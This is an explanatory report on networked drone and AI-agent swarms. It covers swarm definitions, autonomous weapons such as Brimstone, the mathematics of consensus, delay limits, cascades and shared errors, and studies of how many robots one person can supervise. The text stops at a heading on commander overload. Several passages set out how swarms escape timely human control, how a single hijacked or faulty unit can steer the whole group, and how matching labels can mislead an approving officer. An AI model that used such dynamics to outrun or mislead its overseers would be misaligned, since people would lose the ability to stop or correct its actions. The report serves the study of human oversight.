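# Swarms of networked AI agents and drones: how they could behave, where human control fails, and what rules are proposed

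## What a networked swarm is

A networked swarm is a group of units that adjust their actions to one another as well as to an operator's commands. They do this by exchanging messages or sensing one another. The units may be aerial drones, boats, ground vehicles or AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to take actions towards a goal over many steps. The idea comes from animals. Each fish in a school watches its nearest neighbours and turns when they turn, so the school moves together without a leader. Engineers copy this by giving each machine a few local rules that together produce the group's behaviour.

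Militaries are attracted to swarms largely because they could save manpower. Even a small drone can need up to six people to control and maintain it, according to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, a 2026 reprint from The Economist. A group that coordinates itself would let one person direct many drones. The difficulty is explaining how the rules of individual robots produce the behaviour of the whole group. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, found no general method for doing this.

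### Salvo, deconflicted group, swarm

Many drones flying at once do not necessarily form a swarm, a distinction also drawn by an article in War on the Rocks, an American online defence magazine ("a deluge is not a swarm"). In a salvo, a person or a script controls each drone. At the 2018 Winter Olympics, an external computer commanded all 1,218 drones in the light show, and Ekelhof and Persi Paoli point out that the drones themselves decided nothing. If half of them had failed, the other half would have flown the same paths.

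A deconflicted group is slightly more coordinated. Its units follow a rule that keeps them from all choosing the same target, but they don't coordinate in any other way. The usual example is Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile in service since 2005. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) describes two modes for the first version. In direct mode, the pilot designates a target before release. In indirect mode, the missile flies to an area the crew has set, searches it by radar for vehicles and strikes one. Crews can also fire several missiles together. The Royal Air Force first did so in combat in Libya in September 2011 and destroyed seven or eight armoured vehicles. In a trial at sea two years later, one push of a button launched three missiles at a mock formation of five boats, and each missile acquired its own target, according to the manufacturer's account in Al Defaiya's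 *MBDA’s Brimstone Missile Destroys Multiple Attack Craft* (2013).

Published accounts differ on how Brimstone missiles avoid choosing the same target. According to Think Defence, a specialist British site, each missile derives a different set of targets from its position, its number and the order of release. The Straits Times gives a simpler version, in which the first missile takes the highest-priority target, the second takes the next, and so on. Neither version requires the missiles to exchange messages. But Justin Bronk, an air-power specialist at the Royal United Services Institute in London, says in *Ukraine drone warfare reignites the race for killer robots* that they "communicate between each other". Think Defence's account is more detailed and probably safer to rely on. If Bronk is right, a Brimstone salvo would already meet the minimum requirement for a swarm.

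When missiles divide targets by a sorting rule and don't exchange messages, a failed missile's target is left standing because the others receive no signal that it failed. MBDA, which makes Brimstone, has been developing data links that would let later missiles re-allocate priority targets after a loss, according to Aviation Week's *Spear 3 Missile Will Be MBDA’s First Collaborative Orchestrike Weapon* (2024). A group becomes a true swarm once its units respond to what happens to each other during the attack.

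Writers disagree about how strictly to define a swarm. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli require only that robots coordinate their actions towards a common goal, and they report that experts put the minimum size anywhere from two units to forty. Bates and Quick (2025), in *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet*, require a group with no leader and no central controller, whose members use short-range links to maintain a shared, current picture of the situation even while an enemy jams the connection to headquarters. This excludes both a hundred drones under one operator and a leader drone with followers. By their standard they had seen "no evidence of true drone swarming, anywhere". Bates runs a company that sells software of the kind they call for, which is some reason for caution about their definition. The looser definition is more useful for questions of human control, since a group with a leader drone can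 also spread an error or act faster than its operator can follow.

### One engagement, step by step

In an imaginary case, twelve armed drones search a stretch of road for armoured vehicles. Before launch, people set the area, the time limit and the kinds of target. These limits may be most of the control they ever have. When the US Air Force began testing Perdix, a group of 103 very small drones that an aircraft released in flight, planners asked for a flight plan for each drone. There were no such plans, because the drones worked out their own paths in the air. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli report that the planners had to move from "you need a flight plan" to "you need a box".

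*Detection.* A camera or radar on one drone picks up a shape. A person may watch the video and steer the sensor, or the drones can search without a person and divide the road among themselves.

*Labelling.* Software compares the shape with stored examples and attaches a label, such as "armoured vehicle". A person may look at the image and correct the label. If no one checks, the software accepts any match that meets a threshold its designers set. The Brimstone missile does a version of this on board, matching its radar image against a library of targets.

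*Sharing.* The drone sends the position and label to the other eleven. Linked sensors and databases form a shared surveillance network when they give all units the same information about where people and objects are and what they are. A person may check entries before they are sent, but sharing them fast enough to be useful will normally require automation. If one drone has mislabelled a bus as a troop carrier, the other eleven will record the same mistake without having observed the bus themselves. Engineers call a single fault that misleads many units at once a common-mode error.

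*Allotment.* The group settles which drone goes to which target. A person would probably pick the target and authorise the group as a whole, leaving the software to pick the drones by their distance and payload, because assigning every drone by hand becomes unworkable as numbers grow. Many designs do this with a consensus algorithm, in which units repeatedly adjust their values towards those of their neighbours until they agree. For example, each drone might send out a bid, a figure for how well placed it is, and compare it with the bids it receives. After some rounds, all the drones hold the same list of assignments.

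*Attack.* Unlike every earlier step, this one cannot be corrected. A person may have to approve the strike, may only be able to stop it, or may be able to do neither. The drone can fly the last stretch and detonate on its own.

*Report.* The attacking drone, or another nearby, records a hit or a miss and adds the result to the shared picture. A person may judge the damage from video, and the software may mark the target as destroyed or send another drone. Nemyx, a program from the American company Auterion, automatically gives a lost drone's target to another drone. The Straits Times reports that the operator selects the target and "the software does the rest". In that arrangement, the operator approves a target once, which leaves open whether the approval should still hold for a second drone that arrives later, when other people may be beside the target.

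An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* to the UK Parliament, quotes almost the same wording from the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO, 2014) quotes it from Christof Heyns, a UN special rapporteur. The user may therefore not know which target the weapon will strike, or when and where, according to a 2026 explainer from the Turkish broadcaster A News. Such weapons need not use AI. Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a ban, says in *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* that systems that detect a target by sensor and fire at it have existed for years, mostly as fixed defences with their operators beside them.

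The category's boundaries are unclear. The US directive has a separate class of "semi-autonomous" weapons, which includes homing munitions for target categories that people specify in advance. Brimstone in its indirect mode could plausibly belong to that class, although Bronk describes the missile as close to truly independent of humans. Autonomy and swarming are also separate properties. A missile can select its own target while flying alone, and drones that carry cameras rather than weapons can coordinate as a swarm.

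### Central, hierarchical and distributed direction

Someone or something has to turn an order into tasks for each unit. Under central direction, all units send their data to one controller, which may itself be one of the drones, and the controller assigns tasks to each unit. Under hierarchical direction, the order goes to several squad leaders, each with its own group. Under distributed direction, the order goes to every unit, and the units settle the details by voting, holding an auction or reacting to what their neighbours do.

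| Form of direction | When a link fails | When a leader fails |
|---|---|---|
| Central | The unit at the far end gets no new tasks | The whole group loses coordination unless a successor takes over |
| Hierarchical | One unit drops out, or a whole squad if the link ran to its leader | One squad loses direction and the others carry on |
| Distributed | Units on either side of the break follow the same rules with different pictures | There is no leader to lose |

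Designers can make a centrally directed swarm less dependent on a single leader by naming successors in advance, such as the remaining drone with the lowest identification number. This works only if the successor has the equipment to lead. Squad leaders make the swarm more resilient, but each layer takes time to pass on an order. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli report that this arrangement suits small groups best.

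Distributed control has its own drawbacks. Scharre (2015) notes in *Commanding the Swarm* that a central planner with enough bandwidth can reach a good plan quickly, while a leaderless group may need several rounds of exchange to find the best solution. However, an enemy cannot cripple or hijack a leaderless group through one controller. The greater drawback is that when units merely react to each other, even engineers who know each unit's design find it very hard to predict what the group will do. One remedy is to give every drone a fixed library of behaviours and let the operator choose among them. This makes the group easier to predict, but it copes badly with situations the library does not cover.

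Ekelhof and Persi Paoli ranked the forms of direction on predictability, the operator's influence, speed, resilience and technical sophistication, and none came out best on all five. The ranking is their judgement, not a measurement, but the conflict between resilience and operator control is hard to avoid. A group that keeps going when an enemy cuts its links will also keep going when this cuts it off from its own commander. An order to stop then reaches some units late or not at all. Real designs mix the forms, for example by using a leader to set the route and consensus to share data, so the table describes parts of a swarm more often than a whole one.

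### In, on and out of the loop

People debating autonomous weapons distinguish three levels of human control. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, attacks need no approval, but a person can watch and stop them. With a human out of the loop, no person is involved after launch.

The terms were developed to describe a single weapon and a single decision. A swarm makes many decisions, and people can have a different role in each. In the example of the road, humans are out of the loop for labelling and sharing, in which nobody takes part. An officer is on the loop for the allotment, which the officer watches on a screen and can halt, and in the loop for the strikes, each of which the same officer must approve. Scharre suggests splitting the work between people as well, with one person monitoring the state of the vehicles, another setting goals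 and a third approving the use of force. A Ukrainian system called Pasika divides the work similarly. Its drones fly to an area and circle there by themselves, communicating by radio, until someone instructs them to strike targets that the operator has identified.

The same weapon can also be under more human control in one war than in another. Brimstone's designers built the missile to find tanks on its own on a Cold War battlefield. Over Iraq and Syria, the rules of engagement required crews to identify the target by eye and lock on before launch, so they used a later, laser-guided version under human control from target selection to impact, according to UST Media. The software could still search for targets, but the rules kept crews from using that ability.

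For this reason, the phrase "human in the loop" means little unless it is clear which step the human approves. FlightGlobal quotes MBDA as saying that its planned collaborating missiles will keep "a human operator in the loop", but this does not specify whether the operator approves a mission, a target or each missile's final choice. Approval at the last step can also fail, because the officer who approves a strike on the troop carrier sees the label and position that the network supplies. If the vehicle is actually a bus and the screen shows nothing else, the officer cannot detect the error.

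### Drones and software agents

Drone swarms and groups of AI agents share three features that matter for control. Both coordinate by messages, so a false message can spread through either. Both often run copies of one model, which tend to make the same mistake when given the same input, so they are a much weaker check on each other than the same number of people would be. Both can complete several rounds of exchange before a supervisor has read the first.

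The differences between drones and software agents are physical. A drone has a battery, a limited range and a price, and each new one has to be built. A software agent can act on any system it has access to, wherever that system is, and an operator with enough computing power can start a thousand more copies in minutes. Unlike a drone's attack, much of what a software agent does can be undone from a backup, though stolen data and payments that have already been transferred onward can't be recovered. Experiments with software agents are therefore decent evidence of how groups coordinate and how errors spread among copies, but much weaker evidence of how an armed group would cope with jammed radios, bad weather and losses.

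That limit matters because there is little direct evidence. The public record on armed swarms covers only groups far smaller than thousands. The Ukrainian company Swarmer reportedly had its first combat success with three drones under one operator, and it says it has tested up to 25. For anything larger, we have to rely on theory, experiments and the record of other linked systems to judge how such groups behave, where human control fails, and what rules would help.

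## What theory says about fast, tightly linked groups

Mathematical models are so far the only source of evidence about swarms of thousands, because adding units to a model takes almost no effort. The results below concern how local rules produce group motion, how fast a group can agree before message delays make it oscillate, how one unit's change of state spreads to the rest, and how much information a thousand observers provide when they make the same mistakes. Each result holds only under its own assumptions, some of which fit drone swarms badly.

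### Group motion from local rules

Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, animated flocks of birds on a computer without scripting a path for each bird. Every simulated bird followed three rules, in order of priority: avoid collisions with nearby flockmates, match their speed and heading, and stay close to them. None of the rules refers to the flock as a whole, yet birds that started near one another soon settled on a common heading and turned together. They split to pass an obstacle, and small flocks merged when they met. Reynolds judged the result mainly by eye and admitted that the simulation's validity was hard to measure. His work shows that local rules are enough to produce something that looks like flocking, but it doesn't show that real birds use these rules.

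The rules worked only when each bird had a short-range view. An earlier version steered every bird towards the centre of the whole flock, which made a widely scattered flock converge on that point all at once. Reynolds concluded that flocking depends on "a limited, localized view of the world". A shared surveillance network removes this limit. Drones with the same surveillance data and the same rule, such as "go to the most valuable target", would probably all head for the same place unless a separate step divided the targets among them.

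Reynolds also found that rules can cancel each other out. If one rule would turn a bird left and another would turn it right, averaging the two sends it straight on, perhaps into a wall. He fixed this by allocating the bird's limited acceleration to the most urgent rule first. Even then he could not predict how a flock would move, although the same starting positions always produced the same motion. He could lead the whole flock by moving a target point ahead of it, but he could not directly control where any one bird went. An operator who gives a swarm a "box" instead of flight plans is in much the same position.

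In 1995 the physicists Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues modeled flocking with a single rule in *Novel type of phase transition in a system of self-driven particles*. They simulated points moving at constant speed across a flat square. At each step, every point took the average direction of all the points within a fixed radius, including itself, plus a random error. The physicists varied the size of the error (the noise) and the number of points per unit area (the density). They measured the group's alignment on a scale from 0, for random directions, to 1, when all the points move the same way.

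With few points and little noise, small groups formed and moved off in different directions. With many points and a lot of noise, the motion was close to random. With many points and little noise, they all ended up moving the same way, in a direction that the rule did not favour. At a density that puts only about 1.3 other points within range of each point on average, Vicsek and colleagues estimated that a very large group would keep a common direction until the noise reached 2.9 radians, which means each point could be off by up to about 83 degrees to either side at every step. They attributed this tolerance for noise to the points changing neighbours as they move, which carries information much further than the radius of any one point.

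The original paper describes this model's shift from disorder to order as continuous, with alignment growing from zero as the noise drops below the critical level, although people often cite the model as an example of an abrupt shift. The growth is steep. On the fitted curve, a group whose noise rises from 10% below the critical level to 1% below it loses nearly two-thirds of its alignment. Physicists have argued ever since about whether the transition is continuous. *Phase transitions in swarming systems* (2009), a review of the debate, reports a continuous transition in slow-moving groups of up to 131,044 points. *Transient phases in the Vicsek model of flocking* (2018) treats it as settled that the transition is a 	jump, like that between a gas and a liquid. In 2024, Yan still listed the nature of the transition as an open problem in *Mechanism of the Nonequilibrium Phase Transition in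 Self-Propelled Particles with Alignment*.

The dispute matters in practice because an operator would see alignment fall gradually in a continuous transition but would get little warning of a jump. A jump also usually comes with hysteresis, which means that returning the noise to its earlier level does not restore the order. In a drone swarm, noise would correspond to wind, sensor errors and garbled messages, and density to the number of neighbours in range, which falls as drones go down. With either kind of transition, the model suggests that a modest worsening of conditions can make a group lose its common direction. It probably overstates the danger for most real drones, because they have a compass and a destination, which the points in the model lack.

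### Agreement, speed and delay

Moving in the same direction is a simple kind of agreement. A swarm also has to agree quickly on quantities such as a meeting point, an altitude or the estimated position of a target. *Consensus problems in networks of agents with switching topology and time-delays* (Olfati-Saber and Murray, 2004) links the speed of agreement to the shape of the network and analyses how message delays affect agreement. *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray, 2007) combines these results with related work.

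Each unit i holds a number xᵢ and changes it at the rate

dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ (xⱼ − xᵢ),

where the sum runs over the unit's neighbours and aᵢⱼ is the weight of the link, meaning how strongly unit i responds to unit j. Suppose three drones fly at 100, 110 and 150 metres, with links of weight 1 per second between all of them. The lowest starts to climb at (110 − 100) + (150 − 100) = 60 metres per second, the middle one climbs at 30 and the highest descends at 90. These rates add up to zero, so the average stays at 120 metres, and all three drones end up there. (Real drones could not change altitude that fast, a point that matters later.)

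The speed at which the group settles can be calculated from the network's Laplacian matrix, a table with one row and one column for each unit. Each diagonal cell holds the total weight of one unit's links, and the other cells hold the weight of each link with a minus sign. The matrix has a set of numbers called eigenvalues, each of which gives the rate at which one pattern of disagreement fades. The smallest eigenvalue is always zero and corresponds to full agreement, where there is nothing left to correct. The second-smallest, λ₂, corresponds to the pattern that fades most slowly, so it sets the settling rate of the whole group. The time constant, 1/λ₂, is the time this slowest pattern takes to shrink to about 37% of its original size.

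Delay turns correction into overshoot. Suppose every figure that a drone acts on, including its own altitude, is τ seconds old. A drone that has already reached the right altitude goes on climbing, because the old figures still show it as too low. When the figures catch up, it has to descend, and it then descends too far. Olfati-Saber and Murray proved that the group still settles on the average if, and only if,

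τ < π/(2λmax),

where λmax is the largest eigenvalue. This is the delay limit. The largest eigenvalue belongs to the pattern that the group corrects fastest, and fast correction on stale data is what overshoots first. Exactly at the limit the group oscillates for ever, as *Modeling and optimizing a distributed power network* (2013) notes in applying the same rule to electricity grids, and each full swing lasts four times the delay. Beyond the limit the swings grow. Fading swings appear much earlier, once the delay passes about a quarter of the limit.

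In a group of 1,000 units where every unit is linked to every other with weight 1 per second, each unit responds to 999 neighbours at once, and every nonzero eigenvalue is 1,000 per second. The time constant is therefore 1 millisecond, and the delay limit is π/2,000 of a second, or about 1.6 milliseconds. The delay on many ordinary radio links would probably exceed that limit.

If the same units are arranged in a ring, each linked to its two neighbours, the largest eigenvalue drops to 4 per second, which raises the delay limit to π/8, or 0.39 seconds. But λ₂ falls to about 0.00004 per second, so the time constant is about 25,000 seconds, or 7 hours, far longer than a small drone can fly. The slowest pattern to correct is one in which half the ring is too high and the other half too low, because corrections have to pass from neighbour to neighbour all the way round.

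| Network of 1,000 units | Time constant | Delay limit |
|---|---|---|
| All-to-all, weight 1 per second | 1 ms | 1.6 ms |
| All-to-all, weight 0.001 per second | 1 s | 1.6 s |
| One hub with a link to each other unit, weight 1 per second | 1 s | 1.6 ms |
| Ring, two neighbours each, weight 1 per second | 7 hours | 0.39 s |
| Ring, ten nearest neighbours each, weight 1 per second | 8 minutes | 0.12 s |
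| Ten neighbours each with random long-range links, weight 1 per second | 0.3 s | at least 0.08 s |

The second row shows the simplest fix. Making every link a thousand times weaker lets the all-to-all group tolerate a thousand times more delay but makes it a thousand times slower. Weakening the links always changes both figures by the same factor, so a designer can gain delay tolerance this way only by giving up speed. Whatever the link weight, disagreement in an all-to-all group under this rule cannot fade with a time constant shorter than the delay.

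Changing the shape of the network to include random long-range links can do much better. According to a review by Olfati-Saber and colleagues, such links can raise the settling rate of a 1,000-unit network in which each unit has ten neighbours more than 1,500-fold, which gives the 0.3 seconds in the last row. In a separate simulation with 100 units and 300 links, random rewiring made agreement about 22 times faster. But long-range radio links are probably the hardest for a drone swarm to maintain when an enemy is jamming. The hub network in the third row is as fragile as the all-to-all one and a thousand times slower, so Olfati-Saber and colleagues advise against building networks with hubs when the aim is agreement.

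Message traffic sets another limit. Radios send updates in rounds, and the standard guarantee of agreement holds only if the time between rounds is shorter than one divided by the largest total link weight of any unit. In the all-to-all group, with each link at weight 1 per second, that means about 1,000 rounds a second. With 1,000 units broadcasting each round, the network would have to carry about a million messages a second.

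#### When the delay limit applies

The limit depends on the assumption that a unit's knowledge of its own value is as late as its knowledge of its neighbours' values. Moreau (2008), in *Stability of continuous-time distributed consensus algorithms*, studied units that know their own value at once and receive only their neighbours' values late. Such a group still reaches agreement under any fixed delay, however long. This seems a more natural description of a drone, which reads its own altimeter directly. Olfati-Saber and colleagues point out that this version does not in general preserve the average, so the group may agree on a value that is not the average of what its members first measured.

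Delay can still be harmful in practice. Moreau's proof covers units that can immediately change their value at any rate, whereas a drone has mass and takes time to respond. Olfati-Saber and colleagues give an example with vehicles that have inertia and a delay in their control. One vehicle on its own was stable. Linking several into a formation removed much of the safety margin, and giving one vehicle an additional measurement, its position relative to another member of the group, made the whole formation unstable. The simple formula therefore doesn't give the delay limit of a real swarm, but an engineer has every reason to expect that one exists.

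One remedy is the version of the rule that Fax and Murray introduced for vehicle formations, which divides the total pull on each unit by its number of neighbours. With a weight of 1 per second, this keeps the delay limit at about 0.8 seconds or more in any network with two-way links, even one with a hub, but well-connected units then count for more in the final value. *The Most Exigent Eigenvalue* (2015) works out which eigenvalue sets the limit, both when a unit's own value is delayed and when it is not. Designers who don't know which links will exist can use this result to choose settings that are safe in any connected network.

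#### One unit that never updates

A consensus algorithm spreads a fault as readily as good data. Olfati-Saber and colleagues note that if one unit keeps its value fixed while the rest follow the rule, all the others end up agreeing with it. If two units hold different fixed values, the group never reaches agreement. A jammed sensor, a software fault or an enemy who has taken over a drone could each produce a fixed value.

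In the worked example's all-to-all group, at weight 1 per second, the 999 working units agree with one another within a few milliseconds. They then drift together towards the faulty unit's value with a time constant of 1 second, covering 95% of the distance in 3 seconds. In the ring, the same drift has a time constant of about 28 hours, so someone watching would have plenty of time to find the faulty unit. In the all-to-all group, every other unit would have moved before an observer could find it, and the display would show near-perfect agreement throughout.

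### Cascades

Many of a swarm's decisions are yes-or-no, such as whether a vehicle is a target or whether to break off, and averaging does not describe these well. In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, the sociologist Duncan Watts (2002) asked why a network can absorb thousands of small shocks and then change state almost completely after one that looks no different.

In Watts's model, every unit is off or on. A unit switches on when the share of its neighbours that are on reaches a threshold, and it never switches off again. Watts linked units at random, switched one on and watched how far the change spread. Units with more neighbours are harder to switch on. In his main example the threshold was 0.18, so one neighbour being on is enough to switch on a unit with five neighbours (20%) but not a unit with six (about 17%).

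If units have fewer than one link on average, the network is fragmented and nothing can spread far. As links increase, wide cascades become possible, and with a threshold of 0.18 they disappear again a little above an average of six links. Just below that upper limit, most units have too many neighbours for one of them to make a difference, so almost every shock dies out immediately. But a connected cluster of easily tipped units still runs through the network, and a shock that reaches it switches the whole cluster on. Other units then have several neighbours on at once, pass their own thresholds and switch on too. The dense links that stopped earlier shocks now spread the change to nearly every unit. In 1,000 trials on networks of 1,000 units with an average of 6.14 links, Watts saw one wide cascade, which covered the entire network.

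Testing can easily miss these cascades. If one shock in 1,000 sets off a total cascade, 500 tests have about a 61% chance of never triggering one. Guarding the best-connected units also does not help much. In sparse networks those units are disproportionately likely to start a cascade, but near the upper edge cascades are more likely to start from typical units, because there are so many more of them.

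How well these results apply to swarms depends on how units decide which reports to accept. In Watts's model, a unit changes state only when a set share of its neighbours have done so, which is why extra links eventually protect the network. In the earlier example of a bus mislabelled as a troop carrier, eleven drones accepted the report of one. Under that rule, a false label reaches every unit linked to the source, directly or through others, and extra links only spread it faster. Designers could instead require that, say, a fifth of a unit's neighbours confirm a target before the unit accepts it. This would guard against a single false report, but the swarm would also ignore a correct one from the only drone with a clear view.

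Units in the model also cannot change back, so it describes a group without error correction. Watts wrote that there were too few data on the sizes of real cascades to tell which kind of network a given system resembles. Single events such as the 2010 stock-market crash do not provide enough data to settle this.

Dense links also protect a group only against isolated shocks. In an all-to-all group of 1,000 units with a threshold of 0.18, up to 179 units can switch on without triggering any others. If 180 switch on at once, all the rest follow. Independent faults would hardly ever hit 180 units together, but a shared fault easily could.

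### Errors that units share

A large group of observers looks reliable because individual mistakes tend to cancel out. How far they do depends on whether the mistakes are independent. Suppose n units measure the same thing, each with an error of variance σ² (a measure of how widely the errors scatter), and suppose the errors of any two units have correlation ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The variance of the group's average is then

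σ² (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n.

With independent errors it would be σ²/n. The group is therefore only as good as a smaller number of independent observers, namely

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

This is elementary statistics, and survey researchers make the same correction when they interview several people in one household. With a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 units count as about 10 independent observers (1,000/100.9). A hundred units would count as about 9, so the other 900 add less than one observer's worth of information. The figure never rises above 1/ρ, so even a million units could not count as more than 10. Cutting the correlation to 0.01 would help far more than adding units, raising the figure for 1,000 units to about 91.

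Correlation in a swarm can come from identical cameras and software, from smoke in every drone's view, or, above all, from labels copied from one shared picture.

The difference between independent and shared errors is clearest for yes-or-no labels. If 1,000 units each have a 1% chance of mislabelling a vehicle and their errors are independent, about 10 will be wrong, usually between 4 and 16, and a majority vote will virtually always be right. The chance that all 1,000 are wrong is 1 in 10 to the power of 2,000. If instead all the units take the label from one source with a 1% error rate, there is a 99% chance that none is wrong and a 1% chance that all of them are. Voting doesn't help, because every unit has the same label. Over 100 vehicles labelled this way, the chance of at least one unanimous mistake is about 63%.

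In both cases, an average of 10 units are wrong. A buyer who tests drones one at a time will measure a 1% error rate either way, so only a test of many units on the same scene can show which kind of swarm they are getting.

The figure of about 10 independent observers can be falsely reassuring, because it measures how much the group's average varies and is a poor guide to rare joint failures. Suppose all the units label a vehicle independently in nine cases out of ten and copy the label from the shared picture in the tenth, with a 1% error rate either way. The correlation between any two units is then exactly 0.1, so the formula again gives about 10. Ten truly independent observers would produce a wrong majority about twice in ten billion cases. This group would produce one about once in 1,000, because that is how often the shared picture is both in use and wrong. For weapons, the rare cases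 in which every unit makes the same mistake matter far more than variation in the average.

Consensus algorithms can't correct an error that the units share. They bring the units to a common value without checking whether it is accurate, so if the starting errors all point the same way, the average is off in that direction too. They can also hide the error, since a person who sees 1,000 matching labels may take them for 1,000 independent confirmations.

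Varying how drones observe is safer than varying how readily they accept each other's signals. Using different sensors, recognition software from different makers, or a few drones that never read the shared labels should lower the correlation. But Watts found that variety in thresholds makes a network more prone to cascades, because a false signal can start spreading through the units with the lowest thresholds.

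### What the models leave out

*Terrain.* The points in the 1995 flocking model move in a square without walls, and a point that leaves on one side comes back on the other. Reynolds did include obstacles, and found that they made the flock's motion more complicated and that simple maze-like shapes could confuse it. Hills and buildings also block radio signals. The simple delay limit assumes a fixed network with the same delay on every link, but in a city the links between drones would change as they moved from street to street.

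*Jamming.* Theory partly covers broken links. Olfati-Saber and Murray showed that a group whose links keep changing still reaches the average, at a guaranteed speed, if the network is connected at every moment and the links stay balanced. Later results require much less. *New Results on Delay Robustness of Consensus Algorithms* (2020) shows that units can still reach agreement despite bounded delays and arbitrarily long periods of silence, as long as they keep making contact again. Such a result guarantees eventual agreement but sets no time limit, which limits its use for drones with half an hour of battery under the kind of jamming common in Ukraine. A jammer may also split a swarm into separate parts, and each part can then reach full internal agreement on its own value or list of targets.

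Olfati-Saber and colleagues analyze only units that cooperate, and say that hostile ones make the mathematics harder. Watts's main results concern a shock to one randomly chosen unit. An enemy would choose the unit, the moment and the false value, and might strike several units at once. The results on faulty units and cascades are therefore a better guide to accidents than to the worst a capable opponent could do.

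*Learned behaviour.* In all these models the units follow explicit rules, so a mathematician can calculate an eigenvalue or a threshold. Software that has learned from examples or by trial and error has no explicit link weight, and its response to a neighbour's message may change with the situation. Engineers can still measure how strongly such a unit reacts in test conditions and estimate a delay limit from that. The estimate may fail in conditions they did not test, which are likely to be common in combat.

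## Tests of people supervising robot swarms

The models of flocking, agreement and cascades don't include people. Experiments with human supervisors do, but most measure whether one person can keep many machines moving and busy, and few test whether that person can judge what the machines should attack.

### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can supervise without neglecting any. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, calculate it from two times. Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance drops below a set threshold. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to bring it back to its best. The formula is

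fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

The ratio is the number of other robots the person can attend to while the first works alone, and the 1 adds the first robot. If a drone can safely fly alone for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, the fan-out is 60/20 + 1 = 4. A force of 1,000 such drones would need 250 supervisors, all of them constantly busy.

Even this is an upper limit, because it assumes the drones need attention one at a time. If a gust of wind or a jammed link disturbs all four at once, the last one waits a minute for help. Crandall and colleagues also assume that no robot's performance depends on another's, which is untrue of a swarm almost by definition.

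In one test of the approach, 40 students guided simulated robots through mazes while arithmetic problems or a second robot took up their attention. After 30 seconds of neglect, a robot with a list of waypoints to follow still worked at about 40% of its capacity. Robots that needed a joystick, or an instruction at every junction, had fallen to zero or close to it. In a later test, 24 people each ran three robots at once, and their completion times mostly matched the predictions. However, people finished faster than predicted in complex mazes with the robots that needed the most help, because they had placed the robots in different areas and ignored any with nothing to do nearby. This is sensible in a search but riskier with armed drones, which still carry weapons while their supervisor ignores them.

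In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood directly measured how many robots one person could keep working at once. They gave eight people 18 simulated robots each, had them race for prize money to find ten targets in a maze, and recorded the average number of robots working.

| Type of robot | 35% obstacles | 22% obstacles | 35% obstacles, small display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at an obstacle | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
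| Bounces off and carries on | 2.9 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Plans a route around it | 5.1 | 9.1 | 4.0 |

More capable robots and simpler surroundings raised the fan-out, while a poorer display and faster robots lowered it. When the bouncing robots moved five times as fast, it fell from 4.4 to 1.6 because each robot ran into trouble sooner. Trust also affected fan-out. Participants often stepped in before a robot needed help because they did not believe it would cope. Olsen and Wood expected people to trust real robots less than simulated ones because real robots crash, so fan-out in the field would probably be lower than in the table. The ceiling is not universal, however, as *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), a large online study with very simple robots, found no such plateau in some tasks when robots were added.

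### Commanding groups instead of units

An operator can get around this limit by giving one instruction to a whole group and letting software divide the work. Suppose a group of 100 drones can run for five minutes on an instruction that takes 20 seconds to give. The same formula gives 300/20 + 1 = 16 groups, so one person could in principle direct 1,600 drones.

The Perdix test of October 2016 was an early public demonstration of a drone swarm. Three F/A-18 fighter jets released 103 drones, each weighing 290 grams, over China Lake in California. The swarm had no leader and adjusted as its numbers changed. The test showed that a large swarm could launch from fast aircraft and coordinate in the air, but it provided little evidence about how well a person could supervise one. *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020) describes a method that gives the operator a more definite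 role. The operator marks regions of interest on a tablet, and the robots communicate to divide the exploration among themselves.

Commanding units as a group leaves less attention for each one. In the example of 1,600 drones, each drone gets a fifth of a second of its commander's time every five minutes or so. A commander who sees a group carrying out a task may not notice that one unit has strayed, stopped reporting its position or mislabeled a vehicle. The commander can still check individual units, but has to know which one to check.

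### The OFFSET exercises

The most detailed evidence on group command comes from OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Its teams sent small drones and ground robots into mock towns that the US military uses for training. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports the workload of the two people who took turns commanding one team's swarm at the final exercise, held at Fort Campbell in November 2021. It concludes that one person can supervise a swarm of 100 robots of different types.

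The answer is fair for the task they tested, but the number includes simulated vehicles. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) reports that the team had hoped for 250 vehicles and ended up with 183, made up of 44 ground robots and 139 drones. On the main test days a commander had 81 to 93 real vehicles, and the total passed 100 only when 30 to 125 simulated ones were added. The commander's display treated both kinds alike, but the simulated vehicles always carried out their orders, while the real ones sometimes failed to. The two commanders shared the shift with the largest swarm, which had 140 real and 60 simulated vehicles.

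The commander sat in a building with no view of the swarm and wore a virtual-reality headset showing a three-dimensional map of the town. The team had written a mission plan divided into phases. The commander started each phase and added orders along the way, such as surveying a particular building. A central program then chose suitable vehicles nearby, and each vehicle calculated its own path. In engineers.scot's *swarm of more than 100 drones controlled by one person* (2024), Adams compares the commander to an American football quarterback who picks a "play" and makes small adjustments to it.

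Control was mostly central, which made the swarm vulnerable to network failures. On 17 November the radio network kept failing for the first hour and a half of a shift. Each network restart also required restarting every vehicle and the central program, and no vehicles went out early in the shift. OFFSET therefore provides little evidence about supervising a leaderless swarm whose links an enemy is jamming.

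#### How often the commanders were overloaded

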